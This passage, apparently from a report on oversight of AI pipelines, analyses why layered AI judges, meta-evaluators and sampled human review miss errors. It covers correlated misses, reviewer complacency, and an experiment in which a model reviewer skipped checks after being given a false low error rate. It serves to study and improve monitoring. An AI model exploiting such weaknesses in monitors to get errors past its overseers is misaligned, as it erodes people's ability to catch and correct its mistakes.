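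Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the model is systemic because it includes senior decision-makers as well as front-line staff. This answers the charge that Reason ignored the organisation, but not Hollnagel's point about feedback. If the insurer adjusts the task agent until the judges approve more of its decisions, some of the increase will come from better decisions and some from errors that these judges miss. The judges, which are slices in Reason's model, have then helped to shape the errors they are meant to catch, and the drawing cannot show this.

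Another objection is that people find the holes only in hindsight. After the storm-damage denial, it is obvious that something should have compared the refusal with the current wording of the exclusion, but beforehand that was one of countless things the judges didn't check. Larouzee and Le Coze describe several critics who say the model gives no guidance on what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace. Reason accepted in 2006 that no experiment could refute the model and said it was never meant to be scientific in that way.

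Hopkins answers that hindsight helps anyone trying to prevent the next accident, because it reveals what the people involved couldn't see. He agrees that it can distort judgements of blame, since a court that knows the outcome may decide too easily that a reasonable person would have acted differently. His argument supports using the model to improve the pipeline, but not to decide whether the analyst was negligent.

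In 1990 Reason wrote that the idea of latent failures would be worth little if people could identify them only after an accident. This objection from hindsight is weaker for AI pipelines than for hospitals. An insurer can look for latent failures beforehand by feeding the judges thousands of claims with deliberate errors and seeing which ones get through, while a hospital can't put its surgeons through the same operation a thousand times. But the insurer will find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and the analyst's thousand old claims contained no example of this exclusion.

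The last objection is that the model replaces unfair blame of operators with an equally unfair search for culprits further from the accident. Reason wrote in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards remote causes. Mark Young and colleagues, whom Larouzee and Le Coze also quote, warned that investigations could become "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was an ordinary human error. Leveson makes almost the opposite complaint, that the model still treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that the final event in the model is the accident itself. Hopkins adds that Reason's 1997 version allows latent conditions to breach the defences without any front-line error, as in the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*.

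The front line of an automated pipeline is software, so the worry about neglecting operators mostly doesn't apply. The worry about a witch-hunt remains, because people can easily mistake finding a latent condition for finding someone at fault. Wreathall persuaded Reason to change "latent errors" to "latent conditions" because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. The manager's 2% sample was a latent condition of the storm-damage denial whether or not 2% was a sensible figure.

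Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model mainly as a picture that engineers, managers and regulators can all use, and they credit it with shifting attention from individuals to systems. They also suggest that some critics had methods of their own to sell. That may be true, but Reason and Wreathall also ran a consultancy, and a critic's income doesn't affect whether barriers fail independently. Their argument that the model is useful is better, but it depends on people understanding the picture in roughly the same way.

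Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested how well 85 people understood the model. Most worked in healthcare quality, and all said they knew the model well. Only 30.6% recognised that an active error is one of the holes. Asked how to make the system safer, 89.4% chose plugging a hole and 31.8% chose adding a slice. Perneger counts both answers as correct, which they are if the slices are independent. But when the insurer's judges all miss the same claims, adding six more judges still leaves 100 wrongful denials a day, while halving each judge's miss rate through better instructions would leave 50.

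## Do reviewers check less carefully when someone else has checked?

The estimates so far assume that each checker's miss rate stays the same however many other checkers there are. That assumption is reasonable for a judge model that receives only the claim file. It is doubtful for people, who often do less when they know others are doing the same job, and it may also be wrong for models that have information about earlier checks.

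### The seizure experiment

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had called the police. Later researchers have questioned this account, but it led the psychologists Darley and Latané to ask whether the number of witnesses might be part of the explanation. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they seated students alone in small rooms to talk over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. In one, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out how anyone else was responding.

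Darley and Latané varied how many other people the participant believed were listening, and timed how long she took to leave the room and report the seizure. They gave a formula for the victim's chance of getting help from at least one person, 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is the chance that one listener responds and *n* is the number of listeners. Applying the formula to their percentages gives the last column.

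| Listeners, counting the participant | Participants | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average response time | Chance that at least one listener would report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

With five listeners instead of one, each person was so much less likely to act that the victim's chance of getting help before the seizure ended did not improve. In the first minute, he was less likely to get help with five listeners than with one.

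The participants who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Participants in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. An insurer should therefore not put much weight on what its reviewers say about whether earlier checks affect their work.

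The bystander effect has held up, although it is smaller on average than the original experiment suggests. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders were not strangers.

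Outside the laboratory, more bystanders can still make help more likely. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%. This doesn't contradict the seizure experiment, because each person can become less likely to act while the group becomes more likely to contain someone who does.

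A wrongful denial in a claims pipeline is harder to notice than a fight on a crowded street, because it looks like any other denial until someone reads the policy. There are also fewer people to notice it, since at most one reviewer is likely to open a given file, whereas the average conflict had about 16 bystanders. However, the insurer pays its reviewers to look for errors, so they have a clearer duty to act than a student who happens to hear a stranger fall ill.

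### Three causes of reduced effort

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible and do less when others share a task. For example, a reviewer may think, "Three judges and a meta-evaluator have looked at this, so it isn't up to me." The obvious remedy is to make her solely responsible for some part of the task.

Social loafing is working less hard on a shared task than on the same task alone. People may loaf even when they fully accept that the job is theirs, because nobody can evaluate their individual contribution to the team's result or because it seems to add little. If so, recording what each reviewer caught and missed should help.

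Automation bias, by contrast, can affect someone who works alone. It means relying on an automated cue instead of looking for information and thinking about it. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system against other evidence. A reviewer makes an omission error if she fails to notice that the claimant's photographs are missing because no judge mentioned it. She makes a commission error if she upholds the denial because the judges approved it, even though she has the correct exclusion in front of her.

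Recording individual results would do little for a reviewer who believes the judges are better at checking than she is. She needs either evidence of what they miss or a way of working that hides their verdicts until she has formed her own. But most experiments can't tell these causes of less careful checking apart, because a second checker who works after a machine may be subject to all of them.

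### Pairs, crews and robots

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, similar to sequential review, in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person could see that the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone. An earlier study by Cymek also found that people put less effort into monitoring an automated system when they worked in pairs.

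Adding a second person doesn't reliably prevent automation bias either. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone at tasks with an automated aid. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid failed to flag, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Training that explained automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. This is discouraging for sampled review, because the insurer most needs its reviewers on claims that no model flagged.

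In a 2023 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, the first checker was a machine. The researchers asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm appeared to have already marked the defects, and their job was to correct its mistakes. The robot's inspection was staged, so the researchers controlled what it missed. Its marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and in the last quarter it missed five defects. The students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

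In other words, the second checker's miss rate rose from about 15% to 34%. The evidence for this is thin. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. In an earlier experiment, Linda Onnasch and Theresa Panayotidis had people fill gift bags alone or alongside a partner, and found no difference in performance when the partner was a robot.

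The images were blurred except in a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board participants uncovered and how long they took. Perhaps the most useful finding is that both groups uncovered about nine tenths of the surface, took the same time, reported equal effort and felt equally responsible. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students who followed the robot probably looked without paying full attention, much as pilots in another study looked at a display of the autopilot's mode without registering that the mode was wrong. If so, the insurer can't detect the problem by logging whether a reviewer opened the file, how far she scrolled or how many minutes she spent.

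The second check was still useful. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 98% of all the defects, while students working alone found about 80%. If the second checkers had been as attentive as the students working alone, the total would have been about 99%. The difference is a small share of all the defects but a large share of those the robot missed, which only the second checker could catch.

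The same loss would lower the insurer's estimate of its error rate. Reviewers who miss 34% of the wrongful denials in their sample will report about a fifth fewer than reviewers who miss 15%. A manager who compares this month's figures with last month's could mistake reviewers' declining attention for an improvement in the judges.

### People reviewing a language model's work

Recent results with language models are more encouraging. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Los Angeles court that handles requests for default judgment, which is a ruling for the creditor when the debtor doesn't respond to the lawsuit. Existing human review was weak. Of 188 debt cases in which the court had granted default judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

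The researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, recommends an answer on each, and quotes the passages in the file that support it. They had 66 law students review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they did better than the assistant would have done alone. Assisted students caught 94% of the cases in which the creditor asked for more than the original complaint had claimed, while unassisted students caught 61%.

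Assisted students sometimes relied too much on the recommendations, accepting wrong ones on cases that unassisted students got right. The gains from following correct recommendations outweighed these losses, but defects were rare, and some of the comparisons rest on a difference of one or two cases.

People do much worse when the model's answer is wrong but looks plausible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants an ordinary-looking task that they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the model averaged 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with the model and an introduction to prompting averaged 26 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time.

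According to the NASA report *Automation*, older research found that people with an automated aid responded correctly 88.67% of the time, compared with 83.68% for people without one, but that the aid also caused them to miss events it failed to flag.

So a reviewer can be more accurate on average with a model's help but less accurate on the cases that the model gets wrong. An insurer's sampled review depends on accuracy in those cases. Every wrongful denial in the sample has already passed the automated checks, so the earlier layers' advice is wrong in every case the reviewer is there to catch. The law students' results apply more directly to someone who reviews every case, because much of the benefit to that reviewer comes from correct recommendations.

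The form of the advice may matter as much as its accuracy. Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant around quotations because earlier studies had found that people are more likely to accept wrong recommendations when given free-form explanations, and less likely when given evidence they can verify. They also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. Highlighting the relevant passages of a legal complaint cut the students' working time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is a reason to give the insurer's reviewers the highlighted policy wording instead of a paragraph on why the judges approved the denial.

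All these experiments test a single link in the pipeline. None of them has a person review a decision that a panel of judges and a meta-evaluator have already approved, so we can only guess how large the effect would be in a full pipeline. Four approvals might reassure a reviewer more than one does, or she might learn to treat them as four copies of the same opinion.

### When it makes sense to check less

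A reviewer who checks less is not necessarily lazy or biased. If the earlier checks really have removed most of the errors, spending as long on each file as before would waste her time. Lijo gives a simple model of how much checking is worthwhile. A draft is wrong with probability *q*. If there is an error, it takes *κ* minutes on average to find and *R* minutes to repair, and an error that nobody finds costs *c* minutes later on. The chance of still not having found the error falls exponentially as checking goes on. A worker who wants to minimise the total time should then check for

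*κ* ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes, where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*),

and should not check at all if *q* is below *q*†. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, which makes *q*† about 0.85%.

Suppose these costs apply at the insurer, with its 2,000 correct denials a day and 500 wrongful ones. A reviewer who received these denials straight from the task agent would find one in five wrong, and should spend about 16 minutes on each. If the judges err independently, 26 wrongful denials remain after all the automated checks, or 1.3% of the total, and two minutes per file is enough. But if the judges and the meta-evaluator all miss the same claims, 100 remain, or 4.8%, and she should spend nearly nine minutes. Even a conscientious reviewer who assumes independence when the errors are shared will miss 3.7 times as many wrongful denials as one who knows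 the true rate.

The model also implies that better judges won't reduce the share of errors that get past a reviewer who adjusts her effort correctly. She will spend less time on each file and miss the same proportion of files as before, until the judges are so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. The insurer would still benefit from better judges, because 98% of its decisions never reach a reviewer.

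### An AI reviewer that trusted the record

Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed each brief and could look up the true figures one line at a time. A full check took nine lookups. The reviewer's instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each missed error, so a full check was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

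When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At 2% it usually checked nothing, and at 10% or higher it checked every line. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, although partial checks would have caught some errors.

Lijo then ran reviews of 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, once with instructions that gave the true rate and once with instructions that gave a rate of 3%. With the false rate, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and it made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the brief, so its ability to recognise an error was unaffected.

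Telling the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites two related results from 2026. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that earlier scores still influenced language-model judges that were told to disregard them. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that removing misleading information from code reviews restored the models' ability to detect problems, while warnings did not.

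This result comes from one model, working under explicit prices on a task where a full check always finds the error. A judge with no prices in its instructions might behave differently. Even so, the result suggests a risk in telling a meta-evaluator that three judges have approved a denial. Like a low error rate, three approvals are evidence that the decision is probably right, and the meta-evaluator may respond by skipping the check that could show it is wrong. If the meta-evaluator either checks fully or not at all, a small change in how likely it thinks an error is could make it stop checking. Of the denials that reach the insurer's meta-evaluator, 2.5% are wrong if the judges err independently, and 4.8% if they always err together. Lijo's threshold of 4.5% lies between these rates.

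The insurer would have to test how its own meta-evaluator responds to an approval, because an approval is not the same as a stated error rate. The test would have to record what the meta-evaluator looks up as well as what it concludes.

### What keeps reviewers checking

Blind review is the simplest remedy when the reviewer is a model, because the insurer can leave the earlier verdicts out of the prompt. When Lijo's reviewer had no information about the drafter's record, it checked every line of all 20 briefs it received. All 20 were correct, so the full check cost money without finding any errors. Blinding a human reviewer is harder, because if she receives only released decisions, she knows the judges approved them even if the verdicts are hidden. The insurer could mix in some denials that the judges had rejected, so that she would be less sure that any given file had been approved.

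Hiding everything would also remove the help that made the law students faster and more accurate. One compromise is to show the reviewer the relevant passages, ask for her decision, and only then reveal the verdicts.

Planted errors address a different problem, the rarity of real ones. In the best case, about one in 400 files the insurer's reviewers read is a wrongful denial. People searching for rare targets tend to miss more of them, and the students who followed the robot had seen it make no mistakes for most of the session. Adding ten deliberately wrong denials to each day's 200 files would raise the rate to about one in 20 and show what each reviewer misses. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, or a reviewer may learn to spot the insurer's fakes without getting better at finding a misread exclusion. Lijo also cautions that tests with planted errors can overstate how many real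 ones a checker would catch.

Separate results for each reviewer show who contributed what, which is the main remedy for social loafing. Cymek and colleagues, summarising a 1993 review by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams, report that loafing is worse when nobody can evaluate individual work, when the task seems to have little value, when a co-worker performs well, and when contributions are redundant. The last two conditions apply to a reviewer who repeats the judges' work. Asking her to compare each denial with the signed policy, which the judges never see, would let her contribute something only she can.

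Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots in a flight-simulation study and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to perform well.

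How carefully reviewers check also depends on what they are held accountable for. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models academic peer reviewers who benefit from submitting a plausible-looking report. Once AI can write such reports well enough, people who would have declined to review now accept and let the AI do it, so the journal receives more reports but less real evaluation. The model has no experiment behind it, but an insurer that rewards reviewers for the number of files they complete would create the same incentive. Rewarding them for catching planted errors would encourage accuracy instead.

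Working with a partner can make people feel more responsible for checking an AI's suggestions when both use the same assistant. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students solved programming problems in three ways: alone with an AI assistant, with another student and a shared assistant, and with another student while each had a private assistant. The students rated how responsible they felt for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them. On a seven-point scale, the average was 6.05 with a partner and a shared assistant, 2.80 alone with the AI, and 2.60 with a partner and private assistants. Several students said they were more careful because their partner could see what they asked the AI. A second reviewer who merely signs after the first would not see the first reviewer's work in this way.

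Feeling responsible does not ensure that reviewers catch errors. The students who inspected circuit boards after the robot felt as responsible as those who worked alone, and the crews in Skitka and colleagues' study did no better than individuals. If the insurer pairs its reviewers, it should have each pair work through the same file together and compare how many planted errors the pairs catch with how many the same people catch alone.

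## How much can a person who reviews only a sample answer for?

The insurer's reviewers read only 2% of the decisions that the pipeline releases. Even if they catch every error in that sample, they could not have caught the storm-damage denial, which was among the other 98%. A reviewer can answer for the files she reads, but whether anyone can answer for the unread ones depends on how much reviewers can infer about them from the sample.

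### What a clean sample shows

If the judges err independently, the automated checks stop all but 26 of the day's wrongful denials, and the pipeline releases 9,526 decisions. A 2% random sample is about 190 decisions. The chance that none of them is a wrongful denial is (1 − 26/9,526)¹⁹⁰, or about 60%, so the sample contains at least one on roughly 40% of days. On the other days the reviewers find nothing, although 26 wrongful denials still go out.

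Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate about one sample in twenty would contain no errors. For 190 decisions the limit is about 1.6%, or some 150 wrongful denials a day. A manager who sees no errors in a day's sample therefore can't conclude that the pipeline is working, because it could still be issuing the 100 wrongful denials a day that would go out if all the checkers missed the same claims.

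Suppose five reviewers share the work equally. The limit for each reviewer's own files is much looser, and the limit for the team depends on which files they read:

| Sample | Files read | Chance that it contains a wrongful denial | Wrongful denials a day that a clean sample can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's share | 38 | 10% | About 720 |
| All five reviewers | 190 | 40% | About 150 |
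| All five reviewers, reading only denials | 190 | 92% | About 30 |

The last row does so much better because the pipeline releases only about 2,026 denials a day, and every wrongful denial is among them. Reading only denials takes no extra staff, though the insurer would then learn nothing about claims it should not have paid.

Pooling the results over time helps too. In 30 days of sampling from all decisions, the reviewers should find about 16 wrongful denials if the checkers err independently, and about 60 if they all miss the same claims. Finding 16 would suggest that the true number of wrongful denials is between 15 and 43 a day. This works only if the pipeline stays the same all month. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that companies keep changing models, prompts and source documents after release,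 so the system that someone inspected may not be the one running a week later.

### Letting the meta-evaluator choose

The insurer could select the decisions in which the meta-evaluator reports the least confidence. Reviewing these should turn up more errors per file than reviewing a random sample. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three small open-weight models solve mathematics problems and then rate their own answers. Reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest ratings would have caught between 8% and 31% of the errors, depending on the model and the set of problems, compared with about 5% for a random sample of the same size. A detector that used the models' internal activations did better, catching between 10% and 49%, but it was less accurate when they applied it to a different set of problems under different settings.

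They also give a formula for the error rate among unreviewed answers, *π*(1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*), where *π* is the overall error rate, *R* is the share of errors caught and *b* is the share of answers reviewed. If the insurer reviewed 5% of its decisions and did as well as the best self-rating at catching errors, 18 of the 26 wrongful denials would still go out unreviewed.

The insurer will probably do worse than that, because the meta-evaluator has already passed all 26. Suppose it gave 6 of them low confidence scores and the other 20 high ones. Reviewers who read the low-scoring cases might find all 6 every day, which would look far more productive than finding one every two days in a random sample. But they would have no chance of seeing the other 20. If the analyst then fixed the fault behind the 6, the reviewers would find nothing while the 20 kept going out. A sample that the meta-evaluator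 chooses can be good for finding errors, but the insurer can't work out from it how many remain.

### Deciding a case and vouching for the system

The term "human review" covers two jobs with different responsibilities. One is deciding a sampled case. The reviewer has the file, the time to read it and the power to reverse the denial, so the ordinary tests of responsibility apply to her. If she upholds a denial without checking an exclusion she could easily have checked, she may be to blame for that denial.

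The other job is to vouch for the system, which means telling managers, customers or a regulator, based on the sample, that it works well enough. Financial auditors do this too. *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors in the United States, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items in a class to evaluate some characteristic of the class. An older PCAOB text separates sampling risk, the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than a full check would, from nonsampling risk, which covers every other source of uncertainty. At the insurer, a bigger sample would reduce the sampling risk of drawing unrepresentative files, but not the nonsampling risk that a tired reviewer misses an error.

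Someone who vouches for the pipeline can answer for how the insurer drew the sample, whether it was large enough to support their assurance, whether anyone tested the reviewers, and what happened when the reviewers found errors. These are mostly forward-looking responsibilities. The person vouching isn't to blame for an unread denial merely because it was wrong, but can owe the claimant an explanation of why the insurer accepted a process that wrongly denies about 26 claims a day.

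The insurer's individual reviewers have little basis for vouching for the system. Each could find no errors in her 38 files even if there were about 720 wrongful denials a day, and she may not know how the insurer selected her files or what her colleagues found. If she signed a form certifying that "the system is performing correctly", she would be making a claim she can't support. The manager who pools a month of results can support a more limited claim, such as "probably between 15 and 43 wrongful denials a day", and can also change the sampling rate. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often refers to human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. When those questions are left open, people can easily treat a reviewer's signature on a few files as a guarantee for all of them.

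### The responsibility vacuum

An insurer could avoid sampling by requiring a person to approve every decision. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that at high volume this removes responsibility instead of securing it. They write about software companies, where AI agents propose changes to code, automated tests check them, and a person must approve each change before it takes effect.

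They define authority as the formal right to trigger a decision, in an organisation that recognises the holder as its decision-maker. Capacity is the ability, in the time available, to understand a decision's inputs, its workings and how it might fail, well enough to warrant responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority over it and capacity for it. (It differs from the responsibility voids that philosophers discuss, because somebody may still be to blame for creating the vacuum.)

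Let *G* be the number of decisions per day that need approval and *H* the number that people can properly verify. If *G* is no larger than *H*, every approval can rest on proper verification. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that once *G* exceeds *H* by some factor *τ*, verification stops working as a basis for decisions, rather than just getting worse. Reviewers then approve whatever has passed the automated tests, a practice they call ritual review.

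At 12 minutes a file, the insurer's five reviewers can read 200 decisions a day. If they had to approve all 9,526, each would sign about 1,900 a day, or one every 15 seconds. The records would show human approval for every claim, and Romanchuk and Bondar note that such records look the same whether or not the reviewer understood anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls a similar condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can last a long time before any visible failure. Under sampled review, there is also no one with both authority and capacity for 98% of released decisions, but at least the records don't show human approval for them.

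Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated checks makes the vacuum worse. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time will look at whatever is quickest to read, and a row of passed tests is quicker to read than the code. Each new check therefore draws attention away from the evidence and towards signals about it. Reviewers who get used to working this way also become less able to examine the code. By this reasoning, adding judges to the insurer's pipeline would lower *H*.

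They see three options for a company: slow down, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation.

### Is there a sharp threshold?

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data and say their argument needs neither a measured value of *τ* nor empirical validation. The argument therefore depends entirely on its assumptions, several of which are doubtful.

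The sharp threshold appears only if reviewers divide their time equally among all decisions. Reviewers with twice as many files as they can read could read half of them properly. Something like this seems to happen in software. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Among projects that accepted some pull requests without review, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. The projects seem to have chosen what to review by its perceived risk. The share of projects that accepted every agent-written change unreviewed fell steadily over the period studied.

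Other studies give a mixed picture. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accept agent-written changes faster on average than human-written ones, although changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. More worryingly, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the reviewed agent-written changes in popular projects, about 59% were reviewed only by other agents and 10% only by people. These studies don't measure how well reviewers understood the code, since comments are an unreliable sign of careful reading. They are evidence against a sudden collapse of review, but they don't rule out a gradual loss of quality.

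A sharp threshold is more plausible when the reviewer is a model, like the one Lijo tested, which usually checked either everything or nothing.

### Is human capacity fixed?

A reviewer can become less reliable as the workload grows. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a person who approves risky actions by an AI agent. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When *C* was 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of actions lowered that to 42%, because harmless requests tired the reviewer less.

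Turan presents this as a consequence of the assumed curve, not a finding about real people. If the insurer's reviewers did tire this way, they would catch only about 40% more errors if each one's load doubled from 38 files to 76. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes a different curve, on which people improve as they warm up, then decline. An insurer would need to measure its own reviewers' performance before relying on either curve.

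Better tools can also raise reviewers' capacity, as the AI assistant did for the law students who reviewed default judgments. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that tools may move the threshold but reply that agents can always generate more work than people can check. That is plausible for code, where a company can run as many agents as it likes, but less so for insurance, where the number of claims depends on customers and storms. At 12 minutes a file, about 240 reviewers could read all of the insurer's released decisions. Hiring them might cost more than the errors do, but then the vacuum results from a spending decision that somebody can answer for.

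### Do more checks distract from the evidence?

Evidence from before AI agents partly contradicts the claim that automated checks displace human reading. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found that people were more likely to take part in reviewing code that had passed its automated checks. In *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023), some developers said that automated testing let reviewers concentrate on logic, security and design. One developer said that reviewers get only "one bit of information" from the testing and still have to read the code.

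*State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) reports an earlier finding, from 685 projects, that automated testing reduced review comments by about one per change. This could mean that reviewers had less unnecessary work or that they gave the changes less attention.

Even reviewers who are not overloaded can rely on the wrong signals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the defects.

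A check probably helps a reviewer when it does part of her job and distracts her when it only offers an opinion on the whole case. For example, software that confirms the date of a policy leaves her more time for the rest of the file, while a notice that three judges approved the denial gives her a reason not to open the file.

### What researchers saw in a laboratory

Most research on human oversight consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) instead observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists tested AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks.

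In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin, so they would have passed a check of the output. When the scientists examined the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

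The project's lead researcher described another error that can leave the results looking normal. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment. He used simple visual checks to catch faults in earlier steps. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs should move alternately, so if the graph shows otherwise, something has already gone wrong.

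The scientists also disagreed about how much of the method to include in an agent's instructions. Their supervisor worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent's success would partly reflect the writer's work. The agent might not do as well for other scientists, who would phrase the task differently.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time when it fails. In the systems they observed, builders tended to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, without giving users enough knowledge to tell when to use them. More records don't necessarily help. In one system Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces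 of American presidents.

This fieldwork took place in one laboratory, with scientists whose job was to find the agents' mistakes, so it can't show how common such failures are elsewhere. But the fly example suggests a way to learn more from a small sample. Insurance reviewers who check only whether each decision was correct will pass a denial that was right by luck. If they also check the reasoning, they may notice that the task agent relied on an outdated exclusion, even when the current one gives the same answer. That would warn the insurer about wrongful denials among the cases the reviewers didn't read.

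### Choosing where people look

Directing people to the cases or questions where they add most partly answers Romanchuk and Bondar, because people with a fixed capacity for review can then achieve more. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and also helped them find cancers.

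Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers missed at screening appeared later in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload in this trial by 44.2%.

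The insurer can't assume it would do as well. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every scan, and the researchers could count missed cancers that appeared later. Nobody reads most of the insurer's decisions, and a claimant who mistakes a wrongful denial for a correct one may never complain.

People can also review only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Their rule for choosing which aspects people judge favours those that matter to the final score and on which human judgements vary in ways AI can't predict. On 3,408 conference submissions, AI ratings combined with human judgements on three aspects predicted reviewers' average scores about as well as human judgements on all ten. With one model, the average error was 0.475 points,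 compared with 0.481 for the full human review. Choosing the aspects at random did much worse.

The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have done as well. The test was also easier to do well on because a language model had extracted the "human judgements" from the same reviews that supplied the scores.

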